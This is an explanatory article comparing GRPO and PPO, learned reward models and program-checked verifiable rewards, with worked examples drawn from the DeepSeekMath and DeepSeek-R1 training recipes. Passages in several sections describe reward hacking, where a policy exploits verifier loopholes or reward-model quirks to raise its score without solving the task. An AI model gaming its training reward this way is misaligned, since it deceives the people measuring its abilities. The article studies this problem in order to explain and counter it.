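# Does GRPO need a neural reward model? Verifiable rewards, learned judges and reward hacking

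## What are a reward function, a reward model and a value model?

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models. GRPO is a lighter variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in much of the earlier work of this kind. PPO trains a language model with the help of several other networks, and GRPO removes one of them, the value model. People often think it removes the reward model instead. The two models compute different things, but they are easy to confuse because both are usually language models with a small extra layer that outputs a number. In one well-known recipe, the value model even starts as a copy of the reward model.

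Reinforcement learning lets a system act, scores the result, and makes actions with good scores more likely in future. For a language model, the action is a response to a prompt. The model writes the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The *policy* is the language model being trained. The *reward function* turns a prompt and a response into a numerical score, and can be anything from a ten-line program to a large neural network. A *reward model* is a reward function that is a neural network, usually fitted to human preferences.

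An arithmetic prompt from Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes a convenient example: what is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20? The answer is 77. Suppose that the policy answers four times:

- Response A lists 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 and gets 77.
- Response B counts 1 as a prime and gets 78.
- Response C forgets 2 and gets 75.
- Response D leaves out 2 and 7, puts in 9, and gets 77 because the errors cancel.

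### How a score changes a language model

Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $R(x,y)$ for the reward. Training tries to raise the average reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)$. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, and $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, so

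$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

A *policy-gradient* method samples some responses, works out for each one which change to the weights would make it more likely, and makes that change in proportion to the reward. PPO and GRPO are both policy-gradient methods. The reward is a multiplier in the formula and does not have to be differentiated, so a string comparison or a test suite can supply it just as well as a neural network can.

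Using the raw reward as the multiplier makes the updates noisy. As *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out, whether a reward of 10 is good or bad depends on what reward was expected. If right answers earned 11 and wrong ones 10, every response in the example would get a push upwards, and the right ones would pull ahead only slowly, over many samples. To reduce this noise, we subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the policy's average reward. The difference is the *advantage*. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and the policy gets this prompt right half the time, the baseline is 0.5. A and D then have an advantage of +0.5 and become more likely, while B and C have −0.5 and become less likely.

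Subtracting a baseline does not bias the update as long as the baseline does not depend on which response was sampled. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and multiplying it by the baseline still gives zero. The baseline changes only how much the update varies from sample to sample. PPO gets its baseline from a value model, while GRPO uses the average score of several responses to the same prompt.

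### The four models of PPO

PPO became the standard choice for language models through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which the reward represents people's judgements of responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the standard example, OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on contractors' demonstrations, then trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings of responses, and finally ran PPO against that reward model. This last stage uses four models.

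| Model | What goes in | What comes out | Do its weights change during PPO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The prompt | A response, token by token | Yes |
| Reference model | The prompt and the response | The probability that the policy would have given each token before this stage began | No |
| Reward model | The prompt and the finished response | One score | No |
| Value model | The prompt and a partial response | A prediction of the reward still to come | Yes |

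Older reinforcement-learning literature calls the policy the "actor" and the value model the "critic", and both terms are still common. *HetRL* (2025), a paper on the engineering of such training, describes the order of work in one step. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reference model, the reward model and the value model then each process these prompts and responses. Training then uses their outputs to update the policy and the value model.

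The reference model is used to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. For each response, training subtracts a penalty of $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward, where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give the response, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. Averaged over responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that the policy has made ten times as likely as it was at the start loses about 0.23. OpenAI added the penalty to keep the policy from over-optimising the reward model. PPO also limits the size of each update. Once a token's probability has moved a set fraction in the direction that the advantage favours, the gradient for that token drops to zero.

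The reward model and the value model are the pair that people mix up. The reward model scores a complete response once. PPO, however, has to adjust the probability of every token, and as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, it bridges the gap by crediting the whole score to the final token and leaving the earlier tokens with only their KL penalties. The value model then spreads the credit. Take response B, leave the KL penalty aside, and suppose that the value model predicts a reward of 0.5 at the start, and still does when the policy is about to write its first number. The policy writes "1". The prediction falls to 0.1, since a list of primes that begins with 1 rarely ends at 77. The final reward is 0. In the simplest version of the calculation, the advantage of a token is the reward finally obtained minus the value predicted just before that token,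 so the "1" and everything before it get −0.5, and the tokens after it get only −0.1. (In practice PPO uses a more elaborate estimate, which combines the value model's errors over several steps.)

The value model predicts the score that the reward function will give, but it does not determine what counts as a good answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a reward model, a verifier or a human preference signal as possible sources of that score in PPO, and the value model has the same task in each case. The reward model stays frozen during PPO, but the value model's targets change with the policy, so it must be trained throughout, which takes memory and computation. In InstructGPT, the value model began as a copy of the reward model. OpenAI used reward models of only 6 billion parameters, although its largest policy had 175 billion, because training a reward model at the larger size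 could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for the value model.

### How people's preferences become a number

People are inconsistent when they give absolute scores, and most reward models learn from comparisons instead. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

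To turn pairs into scores, the usual method borrows the Bradley–Terry model from statistics. It assigns each response a score $r$ and assumes that the probability of a person preferring response $i$ to response $j$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The reward model is a language model whose output layer gives way to one that produces a single number. Training adjusts its weights to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all pairs,

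$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Suppose a labeller prefers response A to response B, but the untrained reward model gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 1.5. The difference is −1, so the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Training pushes A's score up and B's down. Once A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The push weakens as the probability rises, because its strength is 1 minus that probability, which falls from 0.73 to 0.27. Adding 100 to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI set it by shifting the scores until the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

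This loss does not use the number 77. If labellers tended to prefer the layout of response D to that of A, the reward model would learn to score D higher. For many prompts, the reward model is meant to learn such preferences. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost, where clarity and helpfulness matter and no answer key exists. But the preference signal is noisy. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In a separate test, OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from 72% of the time, and those of other labellers 70% of the time.

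### A program that checks the answer

A program can score the sum-of-primes responses without a trained network. The prompt asks the policy to put its final answer in a marked box, and the program extracts the contents with a pattern match and compares them with 77. Responses A and D get a reward of 1, and B and C get 0. For code, the program can run the response against tests. Lambert gives the example of a Fibonacci function, which has to return 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. Some set-ups give a reward only if every test passes, while others give one in proportion to the number passed.

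A *verifier* is a procedure that decides whether a response is correct. It is rule-based if it is a program and model-based if it is a language model, for example one that compares the response with a reference answer. In the strict sense, a *verifiable reward* is one that a program computes, and *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) is training on such rewards. The term RLVR is also used more loosely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, defines RLVR by its programmatic check but includes model-based verifiers among the kinds in use.

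The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) dates from 21 November 2024, when the Allen Institute for AI released the *Tülu 3* (2024) family of open models. Lambert, who worked on it, recalls that the method was nearly called "RL with Ground Truth rewards". The team chose "verifiable" because a coding problem has many correct solutions rather than a single true answer to match, but a test can still check each one. He does not claim that the idea was new, and calls updating on whether an answer is correct almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. Researchers had trained language models on known right answers since 2022. Tülu 3 used its verifiable rewards with PPO, which gets its baseline from a value model, so the source of the reward and the source of the baseline are separate choices.

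### Outcome or process, program or model

The answer check misses the incorrect 9 in response D because it gives an *outcome reward*, a score for the finished response, and D's final answer is correct. A *process reward* scores each step of the reasoning, so it would catch the error.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared process supervision with outcome supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Supervising only outcomes gave about the same rate of wrong final answers as supervising the process, and needed fewer labels. But sound reasoning required either process supervision or a learned reward model that imitated it. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the paper's methods reduced the share containing a reasoning error to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier results.

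Either a program or a neural network can compute both outcome rewards and process rewards, though the familiar pairings are outcome rewards with programs and process rewards with neural networks.

| | A program computes the reward | A learned model computes the reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome:** one score for the finished response | Extract the final number and compare it with 77 | A preference reward model scores the whole response |
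| **Process:** a score for each step | A script tests whether each listed number is prime and recomputes each running total | A process reward model labels each step correct, neutral or incorrect |

The reward in the bottom-left cell is the least familiar. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) allows for such rewards where parts of the reasoning can be verified, but says the typical RLVR reward depends only on the final answer. A process reward can also accept a response that an outcome reward would reject. The script in the table would reject B at the 1 and D at the 9, but it would pass every step of response C, because all its numbers are prime and all its additions are correct. C is still wrong because it leaves out the 2.

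*DeepSeekMath* also separates the two distinctions. It treats outcome and process supervision as variants of GRPO, and separately sorts reward functions into "Rule", which judges a response by whether its answer is correct, and "Model", a trained network. That network was trained on labels from the rule, but it could still misjudge a response that the rule would have judged correctly. "Learned judge" is a useful term for any neural model that supplies the reward, whether it learned from preferences or correctness labels, or is a language model that follows written criteria.

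An *outcome reward model*, in the sense that Lambert treats as standard, is a network that predicts at every token whether the finished answer will be correct. It is easy to confuse with a value model, which makes a similar prediction and can have the same architecture. But the outcome reward model learns from a fixed collection of solutions already marked right or wrong, and its output can serve as the reward. The value model learns from the current policy's own responses, and its output serves only as the baseline.

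*Reward hacking* occurs when the policy raises its training reward without improving at the intended task, or while getting worse at it. The risk exists with both programs and learned judges because, as Gupta and Joshi note, reinforcement learning optimises what the verifier rewards, not what its designer intended.

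## Does GRPO need a neural reward model?

GRPO does not need a neural reward model. It needs a numerical reward for each response, which can come from a neural network or a short program. GRPO replaces the value model with the group's average reward, so something still has to score the responses.

Writers often claim that GRPO itself removes the need for a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning with GRPO*, a post on the blog of the software company nilenso, attributes GRPO's lower memory use to the absence of a reward model. Wolfe's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* calls this a common misconception, explaining that verifiable rewards make the reward model unnecessary, while GRPO itself saves memory by dropping the value model.

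Wolfe's rough figures suggest that removing the value model also saves much more memory than removing the reward model. At 16-bit precision, a network takes about 2 GB of memory per billion parameters to run but about 16 GB to train, because training also has to store gradients and the optimiser's records. If PPO's four models each have 7 billion parameters, the policy and the value model, which PPO trains, take 112 GB each, and the frozen reference and reward models take 14 GB each. The total is 252 GB, not counting the memory for processing long responses. Removing the value model reduces this to 140 GB, and replacing the reward model with a program saves only another 14 GB.

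### One training step

For each prompt, GRPO goes through six steps:

1. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses.
2. The reward function scores each response, giving $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Training subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides each difference by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around their mean. The result is the response's advantage.
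5. It makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on how far each token's probability can usefully move.
6. It applies a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

and the whole objective, which training tries to maximise, is

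$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big\}\right].$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of its token $t$ divided by the probability at the time of sampling. The "clip" function limits that ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token that had a probability of 0.10 when sampled, the objective stops increasing once the probability rises above 0.12 in a good response or falls below 0.08 in a bad one. Clipping has an effect only if training makes several updates from the same batch of responses. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch, so the ratio was always 1 and the limit never applied.

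$D_{i,t}$ is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

where both probabilities are those of token $t$. A token that has become twice as likely as it was under the reference model gives 0.19, and one that has become half as likely gives 0.31. The plain logarithm that PPO typically uses would give 0.69 and −0.69. PPO subtracts its penalty from the reward, but in GRPO the penalties would then enter the group's mean and standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* made the penalty a separate term to keep the advantage simple.

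The reward enters this objective only through $r_i$, so the formula is the same for a 7-billion-parameter network and for a comparison with 77.

In the sum-of-primes example, the answer check accepts A and D and rejects B and C, so the rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. A and D get an advantage of +1, and B and C get −1. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the incorrect 9 in D becomes more likely along with the rest of that response, and the correct additions in C become less likely. A good value model could have identified the "1" in B as the token where the response went wrong. GRPO gives up that ability, but *DeepSeekMath* questions how well a value model could do this for language models, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token.

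### What right-or-wrong rewards look like after normalisation

Suppose that the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and that a fraction $p$ of the group is correct. The mean reward is then $p$. The squared distance from the mean is $(1-p)^2$ for each correct response and $p^2$ for each wrong one, so the variance is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p),$$

and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The advantages can take only two values:

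$$\hat{A}_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

If 2 of 8 responses are correct, $p$ is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response gets $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. The two sides balance, since $2 \times 1.73$ and $6 \times 0.58$ both come to about 3.46. (Some code computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$, which turns these values into 1.62 and −0.54.)

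The rarer a correct response is in its group, the more strongly GRPO reinforces it. If only 1 of 8 responses is correct, its advantage is $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, the maximum for a group of eight. In a group of 64, the maximum is $\sqrt{63}$, or about 7.94. This is useful when the one accepted response contains a real solution that the policy seldom finds. But the formula uses only the score, so a response that reached the right answer by luck, or that the verifier accepted by mistake, gets the same advantage. GRPO reinforces such responses most strongly on hard prompts, where the group contains few sound solutions.

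*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained models with GRPO on one maths problem at a time and tested them on other problems. Training on a problem that the starting model could solve at least occasionally usually preserved or improved its accuracy. Results varied widely for problems that it had failed in all eight attempts. Some helped, but many sharply lowered accuracy on the test problems, sometimes to below where the model had started. One of the harmful problems was a geometry question that the model answered with "40" and no working. The answer was correct, so the check accepted it and GRPO reinforced it. Training on a single problem exaggerates the effect, because an ordinary run also updates the weights on thousands of other prompts.

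### Groups with equal rewards

If all the responses in a group get the same reward, as when all are correct or all are wrong, every difference from the mean is zero and so is every advantage. The group can then change the weights only through the KL penalty. The standard deviation is also zero, so code usually adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing zero by zero.

With a binary reward, all the responses in a group often receive the same reward. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that all $G$ rewards are equal is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight responses, that is under 1% for a prompt the policy solves half the time, but 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to the recorded solve rates of about 215,000 problems in the Big-Math dataset. At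 a group size of eight, 44% of groups would have equal rewards. Increasing the group size to 64 reduces the chance from 66% to about 4% for the prompt solved 5% of the time, but requires generating eight times as many responses.

A learned reward model almost never gives two different responses exactly the same score, which changes how GRPO treats a group of wrong responses. Suppose four responses are all wrong, and a reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50. The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.0071.

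| Response (all wrong) | Reward model's score | GRPO advantage | Binary verifier's score | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.49 | −1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second response is wrong, but GRPO reinforces it more strongly than it would reinforce a correct response in a group that was half correct. Dividing by the standard deviation hides the fact that the scores were nearly tied, so scores of 5, 6, 4 and 5 would give the same four advantages. If the original scores come from a Bradley–Terry preference model, the gap of 0.02 between the highest and lowest means that a labeller would prefer the highest-scoring response only 50.5% of the time.

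The constant in the denominator does not prevent this. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), which trained policies with both PPO and GRPO, includes such a constant in its formula for numerical stability. Wolfe's sample code uses 0.00000001, which is too small to matter next to 0.0071.

The reward model's extra signal is useful if the second response was closer to a solution, because the verifier gave no guidance there. If the difference in scores is random noise, it should largely cancel out over many prompts. A small but consistent preference for something irrelevant, such as a confident tone, is dangerous because it pushes training in the same direction across groups. GRPO scales that preference up to full size whenever the responses are otherwise tied.

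Strictly, the table contrasts graded scores with binary ones. A program can also give graded scores. If four faulty programs pass 5, 6, 4 and 5 out of 10 tests, and the reward is the fraction passed, their advantages are again 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0. If a language model that answers only "correct" or "incorrect" rejected all four, all four advantages would be zero. In practice, preference reward models give graded scores and answer checks give binary ones, so the choice of reward usually determines which of the two behaviours occurs in a training run.

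### What Dr. GRPO and DAPO change

Two well-known variants of GRPO alter the steps that cause these effects. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which stops dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantage is just the reward minus the group's mean. With 2 of 8 answers correct, the advantages become 0.75 for the correct answers and −0.25 for the others. For the four nearly tied scores they become 0, 0.01, −0.01 and 0, so tiny differences in the reward model's scores have little effect on training.

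Liu and colleagues' reason was that, with binary rewards, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that are almost always or almost never solved. They called this a difficulty bias. In a 7–1 split, the one odd response gets an advantage of magnitude 2.65, compared with 1 in an even split, but the other seven get only 0.38, and the average magnitude over the group is 0.66. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, therefore overstates the bias when it claims that very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones, which is true only of the odd response.

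Bay and Yearick worked out the size of the whole group's update. With binary rewards, let $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the correct and the wrong responses. Leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and the division by length, GRPO's update for one prompt is exactly

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

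The bracket gives the direction, away from the wrong responses and towards the correct ones, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the weight. Dr. GRPO uses $\sigma^2$ as the weight instead.

| Correct responses out of 8 | GRPO advantage if correct | GRPO advantage if wrong | Weight in GRPO ($\sigma$) | Weight in Dr. GRPO ($\sigma^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
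| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Both algorithms give the most weight to a group split evenly between correct and incorrect responses. A group with one correct response gets 66% of that weight under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. Only Dr. GRPO's weighting follows the gradient of average accuracy, which is why Liu and colleagues regard GRPO's as biased.

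The bias may still be useful. Lambert points out that prompts on which only one response succeeds can be especially valuable to learn from, and Dr. GRPO gives them less weight. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled, though the simulation used no language model and represented each prompt as a single adjustable probability. With a real model, the choice may matter little. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. Standard GRPO reached an accuracy of 0.526, and Dr. GRPO reached 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs that differed only in random seed. Dr. GRPO's lead was therefore about as large as the difference between its own two runs.

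Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the response's length, the $1/|y_i|$ in the objective. With that division, in a group with 2 of 8 correct, a wrong response of 100 tokens gets −0.0058 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens gets only −0.00058. Training therefore penalizes each token of a wrong response less when the response is longer. Liu and colleagues argue that this partly explains why responses keep growing during such training, which many people had read as a sign of deeper reasoning. They found the same division in all the popular open-source PPO implementations they examined, some of which predate the GRPO paper.

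Their third change, setting the KL penalty to zero, depends on the kind of reward. With a learned reward model, the penalty keeps the policy close to responses the model scores accurately. Liu and colleagues argue that a rule-based verifier stays accurate however far the policy moves, so training can drop both the penalty and the reference model. That removes the last frozen network, leaving only the policy's 112 GB in the 7-billion-parameter example. The argument covers errors caused by unfamiliar responses, but not loopholes in the verifier program, which a policy may be more likely to find without a penalty keeping it near its starting point.

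DAPO, or Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, filters out groups whose rewards are all equal. According to Bay and Yearick, it still divides by the standard deviation, but it samples more groups than it needs and discards those whose standard deviation is zero. Each update then uses only groups that contain both correct and wrong responses. The model still learns nothing from prompts it never solves, and generating the discarded responses still takes computation. The filter also doesn't remove near-ties, so the group scored 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50 would pass because its standard deviation is above zero. DAPO also treats length differently. According to Lambert, it averages over all the tokens in a batch, so each token counts equally, whichever response it belongs to.

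### The first GRPO experiments used a learned reward model

nilenso's post makes a second mistake, about history: it credits the early-2024 DeepSeek paper with using verifiable rewards in place of a learned reward model. The paper in question is *DeepSeekMath*, and it did the reverse. Its description of GRPO lists reward models among the algorithm's inputs, and it remarks that in reinforcement learning the reward function is usually a neural reward model.

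*DeepSeekMath* presented GRPO as a good match for a neural reward model because reward models typically learn from comparisons between responses to the same question, and GRPO uses their scores only to compare such responses. The match holds for Bradley–Terry models, whose arbitrary zero point cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. But the argument suits preference models better than the reward model *DeepSeekMath* actually used, whose training labels came from a rule that checked answers.

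The experiment started with DeepSeekMath-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on worked solutions. The training prompts were about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. For each question, the policy generated 64 responses of up to 1,024 tokens, and the reward model, also built on a 7-billion-parameter network, scored them. The KL coefficient $\beta$ was 0.04.

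| Benchmark | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| MATH | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| MGSM-zh (Chinese) | 73.2% | 79.6% |
| CMATH (Chinese) | 84.6% | 88.8% |

The gains carried over to some extent to the Chinese benchmarks, even though the reinforcement-learning prompts included no questions of that kind. After reinforcement learning, when the policy answered a question many times, its most common answer was correct more often, but the chance that at least one answer was correct had not risen. GRPO seems to have made correct answers more frequent on problems the model could already sometimes solve.

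*DeepSeekMath* also tried a process-reward version of GRPO. Training normalises all the step scores in the group together, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the current step and all later ones. If a response has three steps with normalised scores of 1, 0.5 and −2, tokens in the first step get −0.5, those in the second get −1.5, and those in the third get −2. The step that went wrong gets the largest penalty, and this restores some of the credit assignment that GRPO loses by dropping the value model. In tests on a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model, the process version did better than the outcome version.

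A learned reward model's scores may become less accurate as the policy changes, because the policy begins to produce responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. In another experiment, DeepSeek therefore retrained the reward model on fresh responses from the policy, mixed with 10% of the earlier data, and made the current policy the new reference model before continuing. Two rounds of this improved the 7-billion-parameter policy markedly, with most of the gain in the first. An answer check would not have needed retraining, because its standard for a correct answer doesn't depend on the policy.

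On the 1.3-billion-parameter model in *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO with a learned reward model beat online rejection sampling with a rule. Because both the algorithm and the reward differed, the result does not show which made the difference. Online rejection sampling draws responses from the current policy and trains only on those with a correct answer, all with equal weight, so it never penalises wrong responses. *DeepSeekMath* credited GRPO's ability to reinforce and penalise responses by varying amounts, which it attributed to the reward model's scores. But GRPO also penalises wrong responses under a binary rule, by 0.58 each when 2 of 8 responses are correct. A run of GRPO with the rule as its reward would separate the two explanations, but the paper does not report one.

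### PPO also runs on verifiable rewards

PPO does not require a reward model either. Tülu 3 was not alone in running it on program-checked rewards: Open-Reasoner-Zero, one of the projects whose PPO code Liu and colleagues examined, did the same. Lambert goes through the main policy-gradient algorithms for language models and finds that every one of them can use either kind of reward, and that only PPO needs a value model. All four combinations exist:

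| | A learned model supplies the reward | A program supplies the reward |
|---|---|---|
| **PPO** (trains a value model) | InstructGPT | Tülu 3 |
| **GRPO** (uses the group's average) | DeepSeekMath | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |

The bottom-right combination made GRPO famous and probably explains the confusion. DeepSeek-R1-Zero uses neither the value model nor the reward model found in InstructGPT, so readers who compare the two can easily credit GRPO with removing both. But researchers still work on the bottom-left combination. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes GRPO as a way to save memory and scale up RLHF, where the reward comes from a learned model.

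According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 team followed InstructGPT and initialized the value model for its PPO run from a reward model, even though the value model was meant to predict the output of a program.

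## Which rewards do published training recipes use?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned entirely from rewards computed by programs, but most published recipes also use learned judges. These include the recipe for DeepSeek-R1, the better-known model that DeepSeek released alongside R1-Zero in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on both models, explains why the company rejected neural reward models for reasoning tasks and where it reintroduced them.

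### R1-Zero used only programs

DeepSeek applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained language model with 671 billion parameters, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The company suspected that human examples would limit the kinds of reasoning the model could discover. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 responses per question.

The reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. For a maths question, the accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For a coding question, it depended on how the program performed on test cases. The format reward encouraged the policy to put its reasoning between a pair of tags, but neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning.

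The format reward matters mostly early in training. Suppose it is also 1 or 0, and only responses A and B in the sum-of-primes example use the tags. The total scores of A, B, C and D are then 2, 1, 0 and 1, and their advantages are 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. D has the right answer but gets no more reinforcement than B, which has the wrong answer in the right format. Once all four responses use the tags, the format reward adds the same amount to each score, and GRPO removes it when it subtracts the mean. The advantages return to +1 for A and D and −1 for B and C.

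DeepSeek chose training questions to suit its automatic checks. *DeepSeek-R1* lists reasoning prompts for reinforcement learning that include 26,000 in maths, 17,000 in code, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. The maths set leaves out proofs because they are hard to verify. The science questions are all multiple-choice, with four to eight options, so a random guess earns the full accuracy reward between 12.5% and 25% of the time. Some coding problems had no public tests, so DeepSeek used an earlier model of its own to write programs that generated tests.

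During training, R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The exam took place before the base model's data cutoff of July 2024, so the model might have seen some of the questions. DeepSeek filtered out text that overlapped with its benchmarks, but acknowledges the filter could miss paraphrases. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese olympiad held after the cutoff, so leaked questions probably do not explain most of its ability.

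The choice of GRPO over PPO may have mattered less than the choice of reward. DeepSeek compared the two on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting of $\lambda$, which controls how much PPO's advantages depend on the value model's intermediate predictions. With $\lambda = 1$, which gives the simple calculation shown earlier for response B, PPO came close to GRPO. DeepSeek still preferred GRPO because it needed less tuning and no value model.

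### Why DeepSeek rejected neural reward models for reasoning

DeepSeek says it used no neural reward model on reasoning tasks because it had observed that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them to keep up with the policy takes a lot of computation and complicates training. It had already done such retraining in *DeepSeekMath*.

R1-Zero's settings would also have made it harder for a learned reward model to score accurately, because the responses would have been very different from those it was trained on. The KL coefficient was 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty did little to keep the policy near its starting point. Responses could also run to 65,536 tokens late in training, compared with 1,024 in *DeepSeekMath*.

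DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the project but dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts DeepSeek's reasons: it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and using a model to score the steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires retraining. In *DeepSeekMath*'s earlier small-scale tests, however, process rewards had outperformed outcome rewards.

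The evidence for DeepSeek's decision is weaker than the paper's confident wording suggests. *DeepSeek-R1* does not compare R1-Zero with a version trained on a learned reward. The reward hacking it documents occurred with R1's helpfulness reward model, which was trained on preferences between responses to non-reasoning questions. A model trained to recognise correct answers might have been harder to exploit. R1-Zero does show that program-computed rewards are enough to improve reasoning substantially.

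DeepSeek's answer matchers and code runners used no GPU memory, but they tended to be slow, so the training system ran them while the GPUs generated and processed other responses.

### R1 brought learned models back

R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Having trained only on reasoning tasks, it was also weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages to fix these problems:

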